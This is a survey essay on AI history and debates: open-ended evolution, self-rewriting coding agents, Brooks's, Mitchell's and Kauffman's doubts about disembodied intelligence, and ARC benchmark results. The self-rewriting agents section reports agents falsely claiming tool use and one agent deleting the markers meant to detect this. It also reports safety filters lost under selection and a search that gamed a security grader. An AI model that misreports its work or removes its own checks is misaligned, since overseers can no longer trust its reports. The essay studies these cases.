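Ecoffet and colleagues' main example was biological evolution, which rewards only survival and reproduction. Humans pursue things that used to serve those ends, such as food and sex, but now use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that nearly everything of moral worth, including love and justice, comes from this departure from what evolution rewards. Artificial agents that go beyond their rewards might therefore be desirable too, although alignment researchers usually try to prevent this.

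The example is less reassuring for designers of an open-ended system, who would be in evolution's place. People are glad that humans no longer serve evolution's criterion because people benefited from the change. The designers' agents could go beyond their intended goals in ways that are bad for humans. Ecoffet and colleagues accepted that the orthogonality thesis has fairly strong philosophical support, so they could not assume that clever agents would choose well.

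The evidence on whether people can control evolving organisms was mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to eat a pest failed to control it and did great ecological damage. Unlike breeders, the people who released the toads could not choose the parents of each new generation.

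Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments more than remedies. One was to run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. Another was to use novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is hard because novelty search normally requires running a candidate to see what it does. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that a constraint that works at first may fail as the system changes, so designers would have to keep revising it.

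### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The problem became more practical once language models could edit code well. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. This is close to what Omohundro wanted, but nobody managed to build a practical one. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune also worked on, replaces the proof with a test.

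The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of agents. Each parent edits its own code to produce a child, which the system tests on programming tasks. Children that still work enter the archive, including some that score worse than their parents, because a weak agent may have strong descendants. The paper cites Stanley and Lehman for this idea, which documents its descent from novelty search. In the developers' tests, the share of problems solved on a standard software benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

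The developers also reported that agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for example to run a test, when they had not. They asked the system to fix this, and used special markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. This resembles the deletion of GenProg's answer files, except that a language model wrote this change and its instructions stated the designers' wishes in plain English. The case partly answers the objection that evolved programs knew nothing about their designers, though it does not show that the model had any lasting aim of its own.

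The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its own archive or the way it chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure that modifies them. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that safety features in such systems are ordinary code, with no special protection from selection. If a safety filter slows an agent down or blocks high-scoring answers, agents without it will score better and have more descendants. This requires no foresight from the machine, as in Farmer and Belin's argument about self-preservation. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that a corrupted benchmark can also leave self-modifying agents with flaws that persist in later generations.

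Adding safety to the score does not necessarily solve the problem. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes evolving the code around a language model, using 30 tasks that required software to work and to resist attack. The original version scored 46.7% on the two requirements combined. One set-up showed the system the grader's raw error messages and accepted any new version that passed at least as many functional tests. It reached 100% on everything, including security, by exploiting the test. *Harmony Harness* therefore recommends judging security separately, on tasks that the search does not optimize for. This makes such exploits easier to catch, but only if the separate tasks contain the weakness that the search exploited.

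## From 2017: Must intelligence have a body and a life?

Coding agents that rewrite themselves have no bodies and do not keep themselves alive. Several researchers in or near complexity science thought systems like these would fall short of general intelligence for one or both of those reasons. Rodney Brooks argued mainly from the record of failed forecasts and the difficulty of physical work. Melanie Mitchell suspected that intelligence cannot be separated from the body. Stuart Kauffman and two colleagues went further and claimed that no algorithm can do something that even bacteria do in a limited way.

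### Brooks on bad forecasts

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become, how quickly, and what it would do to jobs. One of the seven errors is to infer a machine's general competence from its performance on one task. A person who translates a recipe well can usually say whether the dish needs an oven, but a translation program of 2017 could not. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had already warned about this error and about "suitcase words" such as "think" and "intelligence", a term he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. These words have many meanings, so when a machine does one of the things they cover, people easily assume it can do the rest.

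Brooks says the seventh error is underestimating how long people take to adopt a technology after its first convincing demonstration. He now adds that a new research idea usually needs ten to twenty years just to reach a solid laboratory demonstration (Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*).

A list of ways to be too optimistic cannot show that any particular forecast is wrong. LLMs also spread faster than the seventh error would suggest. The key paper behind them appeared in June 2017, and by 2023 almost everyone in the field regarded them as the next major development. They run in data centres and reach people through their existing phones and computers, whereas somebody has to build each robot or self-driving car.

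### How his own forecasts have done

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. A forecast like that can fail only if the event comes early, so an extremely cautious forecaster would get a perfect score. Comparing his record with other forecasts from the time makes it easier to judge. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions about self-driving cars by industry executives. Eighteen had fallen due by then, and none had come true.

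| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 | Doubtful, since LLMs are deep learning |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 at the earliest | Something similar exists, but with human help | Probably too pessimistic |
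| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 at the earliest | Correct, called early | Almost certainly correct |
| A talking agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic | Debatable, since some chatbots save notes between conversations |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 at the earliest | None yet | Correct |
| A robot that gives the elderly several kinds of physical help | 2028 at the earliest | Correct, called early | Almost certainly correct |

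The taxis are the hardest case to judge. Brooks admits Waymo, Google's sister company, runs a service in San Francisco that looks and feels like the one he did not expect before 2032. He withholds full credit because remote staff advise cars that get stuck. Their role clearly mattered during a power cut on 20 December 2025, when the cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at some of the dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up. Still, the cars do the driving, and most passengers would call the service driverless.

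Brooks claims too much for his forecast of the "next big thing". He got the date right, but he says he had no idea it would be LLMs, and as late as 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic logic. LLMs are themselves a form of deep learning, so he was wrong about what would follow it.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in summer 2026, Brooks settled seven more forecasts early. By then he thought he had been too optimistic about many of them, including help for the elderly. His record is good on machines that have to move around among people, but it gives much less reason to trust him about machines that work only with text and code.

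### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) asked why AI keeps going from confident "springs" to disappointed "winters", and blamed four mistaken assumptions. She quoted Brooks and thanked him, Douglas Hofstadter and Stephanie Forrest for comments on a draft, so the link between her argument and Brooks's is well documented.

The first fallacy is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People had called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 first steps towards general AI. Mitchell quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. In Mitchell's view, these systems lacked common sense, which includes basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use that knowledge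 in new situations.

She was right that success at one task does not prove progress towards general intelligence, but it doesn't rule it out either. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside games, but GPT-3's successors use the same basic method as GPT-3, with a good deal of further training, and now write software, prove theorems and answer questions on most subjects. In that case the first step did lead towards more general ability, at least for work done on a computer.

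The second fallacy is that what is easy for people should be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that computers could more easily play draughts like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning was recent. Mitchell's examples of things people do without much thought included understanding a scene, holding a conversation and walking along a crowded pavement. Machines learned to converse within about two years of her paper, but they still have difficulty with crowded pavements. She had listed complex mathematics among the things that are easier for machines, so their later success in mathematics fits this part of her account rather well.

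The third fallacy is "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. If a programmer names a routine UNDERSTAND, people will assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and then trying to convince people that it understands. Mitchell applied this to tests with names like "reading comprehension", on which machines had beaten people by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. This objection has less force when somebody uses the machine's work directly, because a program that runs correctly for its users is useful whatever the test is called.

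The fourth fallacy Mitchell described, that intelligence is all in the brain, is the most relevant to whether intelligence needs a body. She criticised estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, such as one report's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, because they leave out the body. She cited findings from several sciences that the brain's systems for thought are closely linked to its systems for sensing and moving, and that people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors, as when they "grasp" an argument. Human intelligence also seems to depend partly on emotions and social biases.

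All of this evidence concerns humans, so it leaves open whether another kind of mind could do without a body. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), summarizing Mitchell's talk at a Santa Fe workshop, says it would be hasty to dismiss these features as quirks of human design, because any general intelligence might need some of them. That was a reasonable position when humans were the only example. LLMs complicate it because they learned from an enormous amount of text by people with bodies, and can use what those people wrote about heat, weight and pain without having felt any of them.

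Mitchell also used the fourth fallacy to argue against the orthogonality thesis. She thought that a machine clever enough to turn the Earth's resources into paperclips would need human-like common sense, and doubted that such common sense could be separated from human-like emotions and aims. But the thesis does not require a purely rational mind. Some people with emotions and common sense still pursue terrible goals with great skill.

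### Why a screwdriver has no complete list of uses

Brooks put dates on his forecasts and Mitchell left her questions open, but Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, tried to show that general intelligence is impossible for any algorithm, meaning any process an ordinary computer can run. Their argument depends on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present, given its goals. For example, a step is an opportunity for someone who wants to climb, and a locked door is an obstacle for someone who wants to get in.

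The first premise is that only living things have goals of their own. An organism constantly rebuilds and repairs itself, and its parts exist because of the whole and serve it. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-making. Because an organism can fail to maintain itself, some things are good for it and others are bad. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, whose designers supply its goal.

The second premise is that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a paint tin, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody can deduce one use from another, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, while a coconut cracker needs a hard, sharp corner.

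Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm can only make deductions from a fixed stock of objects and properties. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks. But a child who also has a knife and sticky tape can make pieces that were never in the box. They conclude that no algorithm can discover a truly new use for anything, and so none can be generally intelligent. They argue that this applies to robots too. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into an engine block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to tell that these properties could help it open the coconut.

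Jaeger has since extended the argument. Jaeger (2023) stresses that organisms live in a "large world" where most problems are badly defined, and *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that no algorithm can fully capture the ability to tell what is relevant.

### Learning uses that nobody has listed

The second premise is probably true, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because a learner does not need a list. Suppose a program has seen people open paint tins with spoons, knives and coins, but never with a screwdriver. It has learned that the tool must fit under the lid, must not bend, and must give enough leverage. If the lid gives way to a force of 100 newtons, applied 5 mm from the rim on which the tool rests, then someone pushing on a screwdriver 150 mm from the rim needs a force of only

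100 × 5 / 150 ≈ 3.3 newtons

Opening the tin with a coin, pushing 15 mm from the rim, takes about 33 newtons. The program would choose the screwdriver, although nobody had told it that screwdrivers open tins. It has learned a rule that connects an object's properties with a result, including for objects that nobody has thought of. The program assumes that all levers obey the same mechanics, and the no free lunch theorems require it to make some such assumption about the world.

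Roli and colleagues could reply that the programmer supplied "thin", "stiff" and "long", and that a program with only those words would never discover that a screwdriver also conducts electricity. This is a good objection to the automated planners they describe, which work from hand-written lists of properties. But a neural network starts with pixels or text and forms its own categories. Roli and colleagues answer that the training data and the measure of error still limit what a network can find. That is true, but organisms have similar limits. People can't see X-rays, and discovered them through their effects on things they could see.

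The argument also doesn't follow logically, because each program may miss some use without every program missing the same one, and a program that misses some uses may still find new ones. People often miss uses too. Someone with a leaking roof needs only one repair that works and can manage without a complete list.

In Tierra, parasites found a new use for their neighbours' copying code, which Thomas Ray had not planned. Roli and colleagues discuss similar behaviour in Avida, a later system of the same kind, and say it is not truly new because the possibility was implicit in the simulation from the start. By that standard, cracking a coconut on an engine block is not new either, because the possibility was implicit in the laws of physics. If "implicit" rules out every discovery a program makes, no experiment could count against their argument. Artificial life may also stall for a more ordinary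 reason than the one they give, which is that worlds like Tierra's give organisms little to adapt to.

According to the paper, the coconut robot may also have to combine several steps before the nut opens, with no signal that it is getting closer. Novelty search had already handled a simple version of this problem in mazes. A maze is far smaller than the world, but the result shows that a program can succeed without measuring progress towards its goal.

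To prove that organisms are beyond algorithms, someone would have to identify a process in them that no computer can simulate. Roli and colleagues point to the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, which they compare with Gödel's proof that no consistent set of rules captures all of arithmetic. They also observe that number theory still works well after Gödel because the exceptions rarely come up in practice. If the comparison holds, the limits of algorithms might rarely come up either.

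The first premise, about goals, is harder to dismiss. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that an LLM's stored numbers give it the internal history that the paper denies to algorithms. The numbers do give it a kind of memory, but other people maintain the disk that holds them, whereas an organism's history is part of how it stays alive. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* comes closer to a counterexample. It describes a search for moving patterns that hold themselves together on a grid and react to disturbances, although the computer updating the grid gets its power from outside.

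Whether intelligence needs goals of this kind is a separate question. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, a philosophical paper from 2018, distinguishes the claim that mind grew out of life from the much stronger claim that mind is life. The stronger claim rules out artificial minds by definition, so engineers can learn nothing from it about what their machines will be able to do.

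### Mathematics and software without a body

Roli and colleagues illustrated their case by quoting the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his search for a proof of Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch. They concluded that such an insight "is not algorithmic". In 2026 AI systems running on ordinary computers helped settle several famous open problems. Either those proofs needed no insight or an algorithm can supply it, and the claim about mathematical discovery fails either way.

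Roli and colleagues also defend their argument by saying that a sophisticated algorithm might only mimic what an organism does. They concede that if no experiment could tell the difference, their argument might have no practical importance. With a proof there is no difference, because its correctness doesn't depend on who or what produced it. But people chose which famous problems were worth solving, so these results are little evidence about whether a machine could have goals of its own. Roli and colleagues would not welcome such a machine, because they think people might be unable to control it.

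Software tests agents differently, because a long project requires them to notice what has gone wrong and change their plan. Brooks recalls asking ChatGPT for help with a compiler for Apple's new chips. It gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist, which he discovered when his tools rejected the code. He told Newsweek that LLMs "don't know what's true" (*The Myth Buster*). By January 2026 he acknowledged real progress in coding assistants, though he considered the field narrow. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can run the code, read the error messages themselves, and try again.

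A distinction Brooks has used since 1991 helps explain this. A machine is situated if it responds to the here and now rather than to an abstract description. It is embodied if it has a body and immediately senses the effects of its own actions. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning when thrown into the air is embodied but not situated. A talking robot head that responds to a person's face and voice is situated but hardly embodied. By extension, a coding agent is situated in a computer but has no body. Its success suggests that feedback from surroundings matters a great deal for intelligent work, and that the surroundings don't have to be physical.

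### Robots in real homes

The sceptics have a stronger case when it comes to physical work. Brooks thinks robot companies train their machines like video game characters, ignoring weight, force and momentum. Suction grippers can work without accounting for these because the soft cup adapts to whatever it touches. They have improved a lot since 2018, while hands with fingers have improved very slowly. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to sense and control forces throughout, and Brooks knows of no robot that can do it safely.

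Walking adds another danger. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to their motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Lighter robots are safer, but they cannot carry much or support an adult. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

The best recent evidence against him comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results that Figure published in September. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

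Brooks had argued in 2025 that companies were collecting the wrong data, but the jump from 9% to 56% suggests that at least some of it is useful. The jump also weakens his remark, a few months earlier, that robot makers demonstrate their machines only in "homes" that are really film sets. Still, 56% is far from reliable. If each task were an independent trial, a robot would complete five out of five about 6% of the time (0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055). None of the three tasks involves holding up a person or climbing stairs.

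Companies are going ahead with humanoid robots anyway. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier. The guide adds that videos rarely show what a robot can do unaided on an ordinary day. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) reports that a San Francisco company has started to offer house cleaning by humanoid robot. The logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to introduce up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that homes may come first. Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55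 million cleaning robots into homes, expects homes to be much harder than the companies think.

The slow progress of robots supports Brooks's predictions about timing and shows that controlling a body is difficult, which is Moravec's point. It does not show that intelligence needs a body. In 1991 Brooks argued that language and reasoning must be fairly easy once a creature can move and sense. Engineers have instead built machines that can prove theorems but cannot reliably do physical tasks such as making a bed.

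Brooks also expects people to broaden the word "humanoid" to include whatever robot designs turn out to work, starting with robots that have wheels instead of feet. In *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*, Popa (2026) describes one that packs orders and loads boxes.

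## From 2019: Tests of abstraction and the case against scaling

Melanie Mitchell's reasons for doubting that AI was close to general intelligence included its lack of a body and its weakness at abstraction, the ability to see that two situations are alike even when they look different. She had studied abstraction since the 1980s, when Douglas Hofstadter and John Holland supervised her doctorate. In 2019 François Chollet published a set of puzzles that test machines for a similar ability, and scores on them became the main evidence in the argument over whether scaling could produce general intelligence.

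### Copycat and the end of the alphabet

Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Mitchell, solved letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change?" Most people answer ijl, because they see the last letter change to the next one in the alphabet. The puzzle is harder with xyz, because z has no next letter and Copycat's alphabet does not loop back to a.

Copycat finds an answer by running small routines, called codelets, that each do one minor job, such as checking whether b follows a, or proposing that the c in abc plays the same role as the z in xyz. The program picks codelets from a pool at random but favours urgent ones, so it has no fixed procedure. A separate network holds concepts such as "successor", "leftmost" and "opposite". When a codelet finds an example of a concept, that concept becomes more active, and the program adds codelets that look for more examples. A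 number called the temperature measures how badly the pieces of the current description fit together. At a high temperature the program chooses almost at random. As a coherent description forms, the temperature falls and the choices become less random.

In a typical run on xyz, Copycat first describes the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", pairs c with z, and gets stuck. This makes the concept of z more active and raises the temperature, which breaks up parts of the description. Z is the last letter of the alphabet and a is the first, and the network links "first" and "last" as opposites. If a codelet then pairs a with z, other concepts tend to flip too, so left becomes right and successor becomes predecessor. The rule turns into "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

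In Mitchell's tests, Copycat's most common answer was xyd, which copies the d. It produced wyz much less often, but those runs ended at a lower temperature, which by Copycat's own measure meant that wyz was based on a more coherent description.

No part of Copycat directed its search, much as no ant directs the talking colony in Hofstadter's book. But Hofstadter and Mitchell supplied all its concepts by hand, and it could only do letter puzzles. Its lasting contribution was a standard that Mitchell later applied to other people's machines. By that standard, a system has grasped a concept such as "successor" only if it can recognise the concept in an unfamiliar form and adapt it when the usual form does not work.

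### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet's complaint in *On the Measure of Intelligence* was that researchers judged machines by their skill at particular tasks, although a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula has weights for different tasks and levels of skill, but without them it comes to roughly

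intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows at the start, experience is what it sees while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from that experience. Suppose two programs with negligible priors become equally good at a game, one after 1,000 rounds and the other after a million. If each round counts as the same amount of experience, the first is 1,000 times as intelligent by this measure. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

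His test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle from the second version of the test in which the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside it, and put each one into the hole of the same shape.

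The rules require only knowledge that small children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers should not help. There were 800 public puzzles and 100 hidden ones for competitions. The first two people to try the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### ConceptARC and the shuffled alphabets

A system that solves one puzzle about "inside" and "outside" may have grasped the concept or merely found a trick that works for that puzzle. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell therefore wrote ten new puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle, and made them easier than Chollet's. About 400 people recruited online averaged 91% overall and above 80% on every concept. The program that had won the first ARC contest got about half right, and GPT-4, which received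 the grids as text, got about a fifth right. Mitchell and two colleagues later raised GPT-4's score to 33% with better instructions, which shows how much a low score can depend on how researchers present the puzzles.

Another dispute concerned letter-string analogies, the kind of puzzle Copycat was built to solve. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved these and several other kinds of analogy as well as university students or better. Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that it relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet many times, so in 2024 they shuffled the alphabet. In an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, for example, if xlk changes to xlw, then bfz should change to bft, because t follows z. Some of their alphabets had only two letters out of place, others had many, and a few used symbols instead of letters.

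More than a hundred people tried the problems and got about three-quarters right, and shuffling the alphabet made little difference to their scores. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got fewer than half right overall and did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so the models' errors were not simply a failure to follow the set-up.

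Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also test counting, because the solver has to keep track of each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Language models were bad at counting for reasons unrelated to analogy. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

This was a good reply, because a program can count positions only after the model has worked out which positions matter. Lewis and Mitchell were still right on a narrower point, that GPT-4's skill without tools depended more on familiar material than people's did, since people didn't need a program to count for them.

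### How machines learned to solve ARC

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, scored 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet and colleagues found that the contest's entries had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by this kind of brute force. Because brute force involves little abstraction, the original test was a weaker measure of intelligence than Chollet had intended.

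ARC was still a useful test of scaling. According to Chollet and colleagues, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC score rose only to about 34%. In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by perhaps five to ten years, partly because LLMs were drawing attention away from other ideas.

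Two methods ended the plateau later that year. The first, test-time training, trains a model further on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. An entry using this method won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. The second is the reasoning model, an LLM that developers train by trial and error to write out its working at length before it answers. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

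Chollet and colleagues released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or need many steps. In tests on 407 people, at least two people solved each puzzle in the final version, and about 75% of attempts at those puzzles succeeded. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles therefore does not mean that an ordinary person would solve them all. The best models scored 3% that May, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as noise. In December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, put the best commercial model at 37.6%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the figure was 95.8%, above the average human success rate.

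| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | Not yet released |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Not yet released |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes reasoning models as the first machines with real flexible intelligence. The foundation also suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained these models on enormous numbers of puzzles similar to ARC's. In its reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the instructions mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had been trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much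 of the score came from that training.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

In October 2025, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues examined whether reasoning models had found the ideas behind the puzzles or only the answers. For *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, they gave the 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3 and several other models, and had each model state its rule as well as draw its answer. The researchers then judged whether the rule expressed the intended concept. They also varied how long the models could reason, whether they could run code, and whether the grids were given as text or pictures.

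When given the grids as text, o3 got about three-quarters of them right, slightly more than people did on a first try. But its rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did, and often relied on superficial features. For instance, a model that receives colours as numbers could pick out the object with the highest number when the puzzle is about which object lies on top, a rule that would fail if the colours changed.

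With pictures, the models drew far fewer correct grids, but many of their rules still expressed the right idea, which they failed to apply. A score based only on answers can therefore give too little credit for abstraction with pictures and too much in the other format. However, a model may not have used the rule it stated, and the same is true of people who explain their own answers.

### Games without instructions

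ARC-AGI-3 makes such shortcuts harder. It replaces single puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid, and nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The player has to experiment, infer the goal, and apply lessons from early levels to later ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a typical successful human needs h moves for a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

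score = (h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. A machine that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a machine that matches people on the first three and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. In September, however, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

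The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses the earlier parts of a long game. OpenAI had argued for both changes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game it cited, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two settings on.

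The adapted score better measures how well the model learns a game. Human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, and preserved reasoning contains no hints about the games, unlike the hand-made strategies that some researchers gave to models in spring. One of those strategies raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The standard score still indicates how well a model can decide what to write down. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

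ARC Prize had expected that machines might eventually finish the games but would need many more moves than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, controls and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public games would not be enough to do well. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence of abstraction than a correct grid, because a player with the wrong rule would soon waste moves.

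The foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals. It had already given the same warning at launch. Faisal reports that the next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether machines can come up with genuinely new ideas.

The result also doesn't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. His formula divides by priors and experience, but counting moves measures only what the model had to learn inside the game. It leaves out the LLM's earlier training, usually on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. People also bring priors, from evolution and from growing up, and nobody knows how to measure these and an LLM's training on one scale.

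Efficiency can also be measured in money, though Chollet's formula does not do this. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Was it scaling?

Chollet was right that larger models trained only to predict text would not solve his puzzles. A ten-thousandfold increase in size had barely helped, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the latest such models still did poorly on the first version in March 2026. Solving the puzzles required new training and new ways of using a model when it answers.

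But o3's score also rose when it used about a hundred times as much computing per puzzle, which is scaling in a broader sense than the kind Chollet was attacking. The winning systems are still LLMs, so anyone who concluded from the plateau of 2020 to 2024 that the field needed to abandon LLMs would have been wrong within months.

The 2026 contest separates the effects of model size and method better than the commercial models' results do, because entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly placed system, which uses an open model with 176 billion parameters. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents each write a program to turn the first grid into the second, test it on the examples, and pass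 it to another agent that revises the answer. For ARC-AGI-3, an agent makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, which Frieder attributes to many small choices rather than any single component.

Faisal mentions a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, that scored about 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That was close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, so reaching that level did not require a large model. But all the systems near the top still start from a large pretrained model, and nobody has shown that the new methods would work as well without one.

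Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, took GPT-6 Astra's notes as vindicating a different idea, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus 2026), he observes that he had argued this for nearly a decade and that an OpenAI product now builds such models. He has a point, but he had usually expected engineers to add the symbolic part, and here a neural network produced it in its output. He still doubts that the ability is robust in open-ended work, which is also Mitchell's main remaining objection.

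### Jagged intelligence

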